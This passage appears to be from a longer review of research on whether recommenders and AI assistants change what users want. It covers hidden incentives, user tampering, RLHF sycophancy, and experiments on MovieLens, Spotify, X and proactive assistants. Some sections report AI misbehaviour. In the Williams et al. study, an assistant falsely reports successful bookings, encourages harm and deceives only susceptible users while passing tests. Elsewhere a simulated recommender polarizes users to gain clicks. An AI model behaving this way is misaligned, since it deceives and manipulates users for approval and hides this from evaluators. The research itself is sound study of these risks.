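A system may have an incentive to influence users and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) says an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed if the system's learning procedure would lead it to the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A click predictor can therefore have an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, but one that stays hidden because its training never connects its recommendations with who uses the service later.

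Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out which training procedures keep such incentives hidden. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point now, and cooperating adds a full point to the next round. The agent's discount factor is zero, meaning only the current round's reward counts, so it should defect every time. Agents trained with ordinary learning algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and slightly alters their settings. Many of these agents learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still counted only immediate reward, but the outer loop compared agents after several rounds and kept those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

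Nobody had changed the reward, so checking that a reward is short-sighted isn't enough. A company that tries several versions of an assistant each month and keeps the one with the best retention is also running an outer loop. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed even without an outer loop in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show. It seldom changed its action, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had produced.

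They also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increases interest in its topic and satisfied users return more often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weak systems may seem safe because they aren't yet good enough to exploit such shifts. One remedy was to move learners regularly between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This worked in the small tests but failed in this simulation.

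Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether a recommender would act on an incentive to change individual users' preferences. They call user tampering learnable if the system could raise its reward by affecting a user's preferences. The system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can test for this in a simulation, where they can switch that effect off.

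Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Based on research about polarization on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users more attached to their own, up to a click probability of 0.75. The trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. During the second quarter it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It used similar tactics on every user except the centrist.

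If eight opposing articles were enough to raise the user from 0.4 to 0.75, the system would give up only 2.4 expected clicks and recover them within seven further recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to converge on the best policy, and they wrote the polarization effect into the environment. The simulation therefore shows that a capable learner will exploit such an effect when it exists, but not whether real readers can be polarized this way or whether a real feed could discover how to do it among millions of videos.

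### Drift without a plan

Users' choices can also drift when a system has no incentive to influence them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated recommenders that are repeatedly retrained on choices their earlier suggestions had shaped. Users with similar tastes came to consume more similar items than they would have under ideal recommendations, without getting more value from them. This feedback loop narrowed users' choices even though their underlying preferences stayed fixed.

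*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) models users whose interests change. Seeing an item and responding to it shifts the user's interest in it, which affects the next response. When these shifts reinforce themselves, interests can become extreme. A system that predicts interests accurately and keeps showing the user's favourites speeds this up, while showing random items and continually adding new ones slows it down. History B could easily have happened this way, without any plan to take over Mina's evenings.

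Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea to personal assistants. In their model a user has values $V$, her assistant has an estimate $M$ of them, and the current social environment favours values $E$. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, each step follows

$$V' = V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad M' = (1-\lambda)M + \lambda V$$

where $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant draws her toward its picture of her, $w$ is how fast she learns from experience, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates. Suppose everything starts at 0 and her circumstances change so that 1 would suit her better. With $w = 0.1$ and no assistant, she reaches 0.65 after ten steps. With an assistant that has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, she reaches only 0.21.

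This assistant serves the person its user used to be, which keeps her close to that person even though the assistant doesn't maximize anything. The size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured for real assistants. She would eventually catch up if her circumstances stopped changing, but Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about circumstances that keep changing. Someone who looked only at her resulting choices could easily mistake this drift for steering. The two need different remedies, however, because removing a reward for influence would not fix a loop that has no such reward.

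### Assistants trained on approval

Language assistants learn from approval more directly than feeds do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to score well on that model. One well-known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

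Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training makes an assistant more agreeable. To a first approximation, the direction depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, measured before the training starts. If a share $p$ of the assistant's answers agree with the user, that covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

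where the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards of answers that agree and of the rest. Agreement therefore increases whenever agreeing answers score higher on average, even if the reward model prefers an honest correction in many individual cases. Nothing in this requires a long horizon. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimized for well-being, points out that developers usually collect such judgments within a single session, which favours whatever feels supportive at that moment.

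Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from this stage of training. Some found sycophancy in models that had not yet gone through this stage, but a later check on OpenAI's untuned models did not reproduce the finding. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to measurement. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. That count depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer, and later training changes the firmness far more. Experiments that vary only the feedback avoid much of this problem.

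*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the assistant on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant learned to respond to booking tool failures by saying that the booking had succeeded, or by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence when simulated therapy clients liked encouragement.

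In the next experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy clients were susceptible, and the others gave feedback that rewarded good advice. The assistant learned to recognize the susceptible clients from their descriptions and misled only them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant replaced the lie with subtler attempts to talk the user out of the trip.

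In most of these cases, the assistant exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The closest case to Bob's in the experiments by Williams and colleagues involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it in the short term and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant learned to encourage users to try it and to leave out the risks. The researchers concede that this set-up is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no clear increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. Their results therefore support Russell's worry about gameable approval much better than his worry about long-term plans.

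In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The episode shows that a model can pass a company's tests, including trials with users, and still be too sycophantic, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed, since several things changed at once. Han and colleagues also trained on reactions from users of a live product. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that their method brought a gain in live use but also pressure toward reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

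The newest experiment shows how some users' wishes can affect what a model tells other users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. They varied the share of users, from 0 to 50 per cent, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

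Before training, the model told about 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this share almost unchanged, but the share rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. Asking the model to say directly if they were wrong made little difference. In the main comparison, the share rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points without it.

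The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault, so it had lowered its standard for everyone rather than become worse at telling the two groups apart. When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly targeted users by goal instead. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This helps reconcile the experiment with that of Williams and colleagues, whose assistant could read its clients' traits. An assistant with months of Mina's messages may have enough information to target her, while one without that history would be more likely to treat her like the average user.

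In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the models in both experiments pursued an incentive to win approval, but neither experiment shows that they pursued an incentive to change what people want. The therapy clients gave feedback on a single reply, and Zhang and colleagues measured the model's verdicts, not changes in the people who received them. Based on Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition, researchers could test for the second incentive by training the same assistant twice, once with simulated users whose tastes respond to its suggestions and once with simulated users whose tastes stay fixed, and comparing what it suggests in identical situations. Any consistent difference would come from its power to change the user. Researchers can't hold real users' tastes fixed, so tests on live systems have to compare how choices change over time among people who receive different suggestions.

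## What experiments on recommender systems have found

Experiments with real users of recommender systems differ mainly in what they measure. Some ask people to rate a film, some track what people watch, some survey their opinions, and a few keep measuring after the treatment ends. Ratings are the easiest to shift, but a change in ratings is the weakest evidence that people's preferences have changed.

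### Ratings that follow the prediction

MovieLens shows users the rating it predicts they will give each film. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether this number affects the rating the user then enters. They asked people to rate films they had already rated. People repeated their earlier rating about 60 per cent of the time, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan. When the researchers showed a prediction set one point above or below a person's earlier rating, the new rating tended to shift in the same direction.

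These users had watched the films some time ago, so the number may only have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this by showing people something new and asking for a rating immediately afterwards. An earlier workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the first of their three laboratory experiments. The analysis included 206 people, who all watched the same 24-minute episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw a supposed prediction of their own rating, which the researchers had set at random to either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Some read that the system was at an early stage of development, and 29 saw no prediction.

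People's own ratings shifted toward the ratings they were shown. The second experiment used distorted predictions from a working recommender, and the third gave each person a series of jokes with predictions distorted by different amounts. The shift grew in proportion to the distortion and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, the same researchers then tested whether recommendations also affect how much people will pay. They showed students between one and five stars for a digital song and asked how much they would pay for it. The students believed that the stars reflected their own past preferences. The three experiments had 169 participants in total, according to the team's account of the work, which Low (2018) reposted on a blog. The Carlson School, the business school where two of the researchers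 work, reported that each additional star raised the price students would pay by 10 to 15 per cent. The effect remained even when the students had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

The stars may have changed the students' answers to a vague question without changing how much they liked the songs. This would be an example of anchoring, the long-known tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The wine bidders whom Ariely and Norton describe stayed close to digits from their social security numbers, and nobody would say the digits had given them a taste for wine.

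Pure anchoring doesn't explain everything, however, because it should work whether or not people trust the system that produced the number. People may reasonably treat a good recommender's prediction as evidence about a song they have heard once and aren't sure about, which would change their beliefs about the song and perhaps their enjoyment of it. The experiments can't separate these possibilities because they measured people's answers while the number was still fresh in their minds. Researchers could bring the students back a month later and let them choose between the songs without seeing the stars, much as Johansson and colleagues repeated the choice between faces. If students still preferred the songs that had happened to receive five stars, anchoring could not be the whole explanation.

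The effect matters to designers even if nobody's taste changes, because it makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Mina would give a performance 3 out of 5 on her own, the assistant predicts 4.5, and seeing the prediction leads her to answer 3.5. The assistant's error drops from 1.5 points to 1, even though it has learned nothing about her. It will then use the inflated rating to choose her next performance.

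Displaying a predicted rating has a limited effect on the ratings people give. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people on MovieLens predict their own ratings of unseen films better than recommender systems do, which would be hard if they simply copied the site's predictions when rating. But part of their advantage could come from anchoring on their own forecasts, because people may later try to be consistent with a forecast they have stated.

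### What people watch and listen to

*Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* (Nguyen et al., 2014) compared what MovieLens users had rated early and late in their histories to find out whether the recommender narrowed their choices. The films it recommended to each person became slightly more alike over time. But the choices of people who took its recommendations narrowed less than those of other users, and they gave the films higher ratings. This is evidence against the idea that following a recommender traps people in a shrinking set of films. However, the study didn't assign people to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with or may have received better suggestions.

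In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for each MovieLens user and randomly divided them into three sets of 250, matched on predicted rating. The site could recommend films from only the first set. It showed films from the second set only in a survey, where users saw the poster and title and guessed how they would rate the film. The third set was a control, and its films appeared in neither the recommendations nor the survey. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

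Among films that the system rated about equally, people watched about 1.2 per cent of the controls (films the experiment left alone), 1.4 per cent of those that appeared only in the survey, and 3 per cent of those that the site recommended. MovieLens doesn't stream films, so a recommendation didn't make a film any easier to play.

The surveys suggest why recommendations had an effect beyond making people aware of a film. Aridor and colleagues asked people what rating they expected to give a film and how sure they were, before and after the site recommended it. When people had been unsure, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectation toward the site's prediction. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that someone opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2 per cent. Including a film in the survey made no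 difference to that chance.

Most of these results fit a change in belief better than a change in taste. People wanted to watch a good film both before and after the recommendation, and the recommendation told them which film might be good. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of information from the effect of exposure, though. Recommended films also got a prominent place on the home page, sometimes in addition to the survey, so some of the extra viewing may have come from people seeing a title again in a more noticeable place. MovieLens is also a non-commercial site that recommended people only films it predicted they would like, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a company used the same trust to promote something it needed to sell. It also can't show whether any change in people's interests would outlast the recommendations.

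Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, whereas a recommendation alone did not. This could explain history B without any change in taste. Each crime series that Mina finishes makes her more certain about what another would be like, while she remains just as unsure about the bat walk. If she dislikes uncertainty, she will choose another crime series.

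*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, analyses a much larger experiment that Spotify ran on podcasts in 2019. It involved 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks, all of them had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. One group got podcasts that a model had picked using their music history and demographic information, while the comparison group got those most popular among people of the same age, gender and country. The experiment had no group without recommendations, so it could only compare these two ways of recommending.

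Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9 per cent. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's streams that falls in category $c$. A listener who plays only true crime scores 0. One who divides her listening equally between true crime and comedy scores 0.69, and one who divides it equally among four categories scores 1.39. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalized group. Their listening also differed more from other people's, so each person's choices became narrower while the group's became more spread out.

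The comparison among listeners isn't fair by itself, because personalization led many more people to start listening, and newcomers may have narrower habits. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for people who would have streamed a podcast under either kind of shelf, and again found a drop of about 11 per cent. Across everyone, including people who never played a podcast and so score 0, personalization raised average entropy by 21 per cent. This figure includes the variety gained by someone who went from playing no podcasts to playing two kinds, which a report of narrowing alone would omit.

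The researchers also followed the users until mid-July, about eleven weeks after the personalized shelf had gone. The differences in listening and variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. During the experiment, people in the personalized group had also streamed 10 per cent more podcasts from other parts of the app. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might therefore affect what people seek out. But someone who discovers a podcast on the home page may look up the next episode in her library, and this extra streaming also faded. Being offered podcasts that suited them better, rather than a change in taste, explains most of what users did. Still, the experiment's two weeks were too short to rule out slower changes in taste, especially as the shelf disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. Spotify also varied how often it showed podcasts on the home page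 in the following months, which may have hidden some lasting effect.

Results have differed on other services. Holtz and colleagues cite one field experiment in which personalization narrowed what people read, even in parts of the website that weren't personalized. They cite another in which a recommender left each customer's variety unchanged or increased it, but made customers as a group more alike. The algorithms, settings and measures of variety all differed, so none of these results establishes the effect of recommender systems in general.

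### Opinions and the accounts people follow

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested critics' long-standing claim that YouTube leads viewers toward ever more partisan videos. They gave bots the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then watched what the person had watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

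This design works well for separating what YouTube supplies from what viewers choose, but it can't test whether YouTube changes viewers' preferences, because a bot has none. If earlier recommendations had made a real viewer more partisan and she then chose partisan videos herself, the experiment would attribute those choices to her.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos to nearly 9,000 people in four experiments. Some people got balanced recommendations and others got one-sided ones. The slant had little effect on participants' views on policy. This is strong evidence that a single session of one-sided recommendations does not convert people, but much weaker evidence about a feed that someone opens every day for years.

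On X, formerly Twitter, two experiments did find effects. In one, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, the feelings of the 1,256 participants toward the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer such posts and colder with more. The researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment shows that the order of a feed can affect people, but not that X's own ranking does.

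*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. The researchers paid active users in the United States to keep a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and switching it off for people who had been using it.

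Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no detectable effect on people's party affiliation or their hostility toward the other party.

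Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on these views (0.017 standard deviations). With more than 3,700 people in this half of the experiment, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12 standard deviations.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to what people did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. By the end, 11.7 per cent of the people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had not. People still follow these accounts when they return to the chronological feed. When the researchers reconstructed the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, they found 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people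 who had never switched.

If this explanation is right, an effect can outlast the algorithm without a deep change in the person. The influence would persist through the accounts the person follows, and unfollowing them would undo it. However, the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for anyone. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups that had chosen different settings for themselves. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits. But people who seek out a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they see, and may react differently when they lose that control.

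The experiment also doesn't show that X steers its users. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one, which suggests that the algorithm selects for engagement. The political shift could be a side effect of that selection, or of some other choice by the company. Showing that X steers its users would require evidence that their new opinions served the system's objective.

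During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably. This is good evidence that switching off an algorithmic feed won't quickly reverse people's views. The experiment doesn't show how the feed affected people when they first joined, because by 2020 they had spent years following accounts it had suggested.

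Some null results probably reflect a real lack of effect. Party loyalty is stable, and a few weeks of reordered posts are little compared with a lifetime of family, work and news. People also choose much of what they see by deciding whom to follow and what to skip. In the experiment on X, the changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to conservative posts, while Democrats' views barely changed. If an algorithm can move people only toward views they are already open to, it has less power than Russell's argument suggests, though it may still have a good deal. But a null result from seven weeks or a single session can't rule out small effects that build up over several years, and none of these experiments lasted that long.

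### The reminder to go to bed

In the experiments on Spotify and X, an effect that continues after the treatment ends is a possible sign that the user has changed. But Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a lasting effect that may have come mostly from a change in the recommender system.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recorded 28 celebrities asking viewers, in a friendly tone, to put down their phones and sleep. For eight days, it ranked these videos slightly higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of its users. The higher ranking ended for each user once one reminder appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 for whom the videos were not ranked higher. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of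 the second.

People eligible for the boost used the app 14.75 per cent more at night during the campaign, and 2.18 per cent more overall. Total use returned to normal after about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign. Since most people in the group never received a reminder, the effect on those who did must have been several times larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised a recipient's night use by an amount equal to 93 per cent of the average night use for all users. About a third of all users never opened the app at night during the campaign, which lowers the average, so the rise relative to what recipients normally watched at night must have been smaller than 93 per cent.

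Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender data it had lacked. The recommender had seldom shown celebrity content to certain people, so it had little evidence of whether they would watch it. When the boost put such a video in their feeds and they responded, the system updated its estimate of what they liked and showed them more of what it now predicted they would watch. The campaign therefore worked as exploration, though unintentionally, and what these people wanted may not have changed.

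The best evidence for this is a lasting change in the mix of videos the system recommended. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared with celebrity content in people's feeds before the campaign tended to gain, and unrelated ones tended to lose. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't rank, did not increase. It probably would have if the celebrities had made people fonder of the app in general.

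Some details fit this explanation less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations devoted to games rose by 3.9 per cent of its earlier level, while the share devoted to celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent. If the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, the celebrity share should have risen more. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so perhaps some people got used to staying up later and received more of what it shows at three in the morning. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit should repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the whole feed, but a new habit of watching at night could do both.

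Luo and colleagues also looked for larger effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have had the most to learn about them. The estimated effects were larger for this group, but the differences between groups were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in nearly every category. The system may have become better at choosing videos for them, or they may have become easier to please. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that people had become more attached to the platform.

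So the system's model of its users very probably changed, but whether the users did is uncertain. This complicates the withdrawal test, because removing the original cause isn't enough when the system has already learned from the behaviour that cause produced. If Mina's cousin borrowed her phone for a weekend and accepted four crime series, the assistant might go on proposing crime series for months. Mina's evenings would be different long after the visit, although her preferences had played no part in the change. It may be relevant that Spotify didn't update its podcast recommendations during the experiment, and that the effects there faded quickly.

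The platform could have distinguished between the two explanations by restoring its earlier profile for a random half of the people who had received a reminder. If night use had returned to normal only in that half, the changed profile would have been causing the lasting effect. If both halves had kept watching at night, the effect would have come from a change in the people themselves.

### Whether feeds make people easier to predict

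None of these experiments tested Russell's claim that maximizing clicks makes people more predictable, although several found something that looks like it:

| Experiment | What looks like greater predictability | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues, television and jokes | Ratings moved toward the displayed prediction | People anchored their answers on a number |
| Aridor and colleagues, MovieLens | Expectations moved toward the predicted rating | People learned about films they were unsure of |
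| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Listeners played fewer kinds of podcast | They picked from a personalized list, and the effect faded without it |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | People followed more conservative activists | They found accounts they liked, and nobody measured how predictable they were |
| Luo and colleagues, short videos | People watched more of what the system recommended | The system became better at choosing for them |

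A recommender's predictions can become more accurate in at least three ways. The system may learn more about a person who stays the same. The person may shift her answers toward the predictions she sees. Or her choices may become more regular, so that anyone with the same amount of data could predict them better than before. Russell's claim requires the third, which can't be told apart from the other two using only a company's own accuracy figures.

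*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) comes closest to testing whether a deployed recommender changes what users want. It uses years of public Amazon book ratings to calculate a "Barrier-to-Exit", which measures how hard it is for users to change their preferences, and examines people whose tastes in books did change. The barrier rose over time. But the ratings don't record what Amazon recommended to each person, and everyone in the data used Amazon, so there is no comparison group. The catalogue and the kind of people who post ratings also changed over those years, so the rise can't be confidently attributed to the recommender.

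A better test would randomly assign new users to different recommenders and follow them for a year or more. At regular intervals, the researchers would offer everyone the same menu, without showing any predictions, and record what they chose. They would then train a new model on an equal number of these choices from each group. If it predicted one group more accurately, that group's choices would have become more regular, since the model would have no more data on that group than on the others. The researchers would also have to check how much each group knew about the options, since people who have found out what they like may choose more consistently too.

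Even if people became more predictable, the recommender's reward might not be the cause, since feedback loops can narrow people's choices without any incentive to do so. An experiment could test this by comparing two recommenders with the same catalogue and data, one rewarded only for the user's next response and the other for responses over several months. If only the second made people more predictable, and earned more reward by doing so, that would be direct evidence for Russell's claim. A company with millions of users could run this experiment, but it would risk narrowing some users' choices.

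## What experiments on assistants that speak first have found

Most researchers who study proactive assistants have examined whether people tolerate assistants that speak first. Fewer have measured whether an assistant changes what people think or want, and those few have mostly studied political opinions, not tastes.

### An offer to change a stale feed

People sometimes tire of their feeds without knowing what they would like instead. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, call this vague intent and built an assistant to help with it. A button appears after someone scrolls past about 20 posts. If the person taps it, the assistant describes the feed (for example, as three-quarters food and fashion), mentions that the person tends to pause on travel posts, and offers three or four options to click. It asks at most one further question, then replaces 20 to 30 per cent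 of the posts with new material at each refresh.

Xie and Qi showed 28 people feeds in which about 80 per cent of the posts came from two or three categories. For the main comparison, 14 people had an assistant that spoke first, and the other 14 had a chat panel that ran on the same language model but only displayed "How can I help you?" and waited. In 15 minutes, people with the assistant looked at 7.4 categories on average, against 4.1 for people with the chat panel. The assistant's initiative scored 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability, against 4.18 for the chat panel. Half of the people with the chat panel didn't open it in the first five minutes, and some of them said they hadn't known what to say.

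Ratings of perceived control were 5.14 with the assistant and 4.89 with the chat panel, so Xie and Qi conclude that speaking first did not make people feel less in control. But with only 14 people in each group, the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about a full point. The assistant also supplied a description of the feed and ready-made options, which may have helped more than its speaking first. Agreement with one of the four statements in the acceptability scale, "I would have preferred the AI to be more proactive", could express either approval or disappointment.

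One participant went from being bored to "oh, I'm interested in photography now?" in about two minutes. The participant may have discovered a real interest, but nobody checked whether it lasted the week.

People's tolerance also depends on how often an assistant speaks. Xie and Qi had earlier asked 12 people to rank three versions of an assistant, and nine preferred the one that commented after several minutes of browsing. They saw little point in one that waited for them to press a button. One person said that comments after every refresh would feel like someone looking over her shoulder.

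### Ideas offered to writers

Choosing a good moment to interrupt a writer is harder, because someone who stops typing may be stuck or may be thinking hard. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for writing short stories that steps in after a brief pause. It uses typing speed, deletions and cursor movements to guess whether the writer is, for example, looking for ideas or revising. It then prepares up to three kinds of help and signals them with a discreet notification.

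In the first experiment, 11 people tried both this assistant and one they had to prompt. The unrequested help made it easier to explore and express ideas, but it also caused tension over timing and control. In the second experiment, 10 people engaged much more with the suggestions when the assistant used its guesses about what they were doing than when it relied on the text alone. The guesses seem to have made the suggestions more relevant, although people can engage with a suggestion without writing a better story.

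In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Zhang, Davis and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 16 employees of a large software company a proactive writing tool to use for a week. Each writer set up "partners" by describing what each one should do and when, such as offering evidence when a claim lacked it. When a partner had a suggestion, usually a question, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

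The partners intervened 1,100 times. Writers ignored 58 per cent of the tags, opened 20 per cent only for inspiration, and used the remaining 22 per cent to have the partner write or revise text. They ignored 64 per cent of the tags that appeared after a pause, but only 35 per cent of those that appeared after they selected text. Even so, they rated the help at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They said they could easily keep writing by ignoring a tag, and that this was part of what made the tool pleasant. A company that trained such a tool on clicks would treat ignored tags as failures, and might end up with tags that are harder to ignore.

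Several writers said questions left the decision to them. Questions worked less well when the writer didn't know enough to answer them. One software engineer received a suggestion that connected his topic, memory leaks, with databases. He had never made the connection, and said it then became "like a kind of my idea". He was glad of this, and a good colleague can have the same effect, but it shows how quickly people can regard a suggestion as their own.

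These writers had chosen what their partners would do, so they may have been more welcoming than people whose assistant decides this for itself. There was also no comparison group. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) reports a similarly favourable response from 15 people who checked a news story and researched products with a browser extension that suggested next steps. They felt confident and in control. All these results come from small groups who knew they were trying something new, so they show that unrequested help can be welcome, but not that it would stay welcome for months.

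### Clarifying questions and less careful checking

An assistant can also take the initiative by asking a question before it answers. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's use of the answer. The study gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half got an answer at once, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements.

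In one case, a new lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the person would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty answer matched that preference but recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
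| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant. Some of their greater acceptance was justified, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had stated. Everyone else received answers based on preferences the researchers had chosen at random, so they had more reason to ask for changes.

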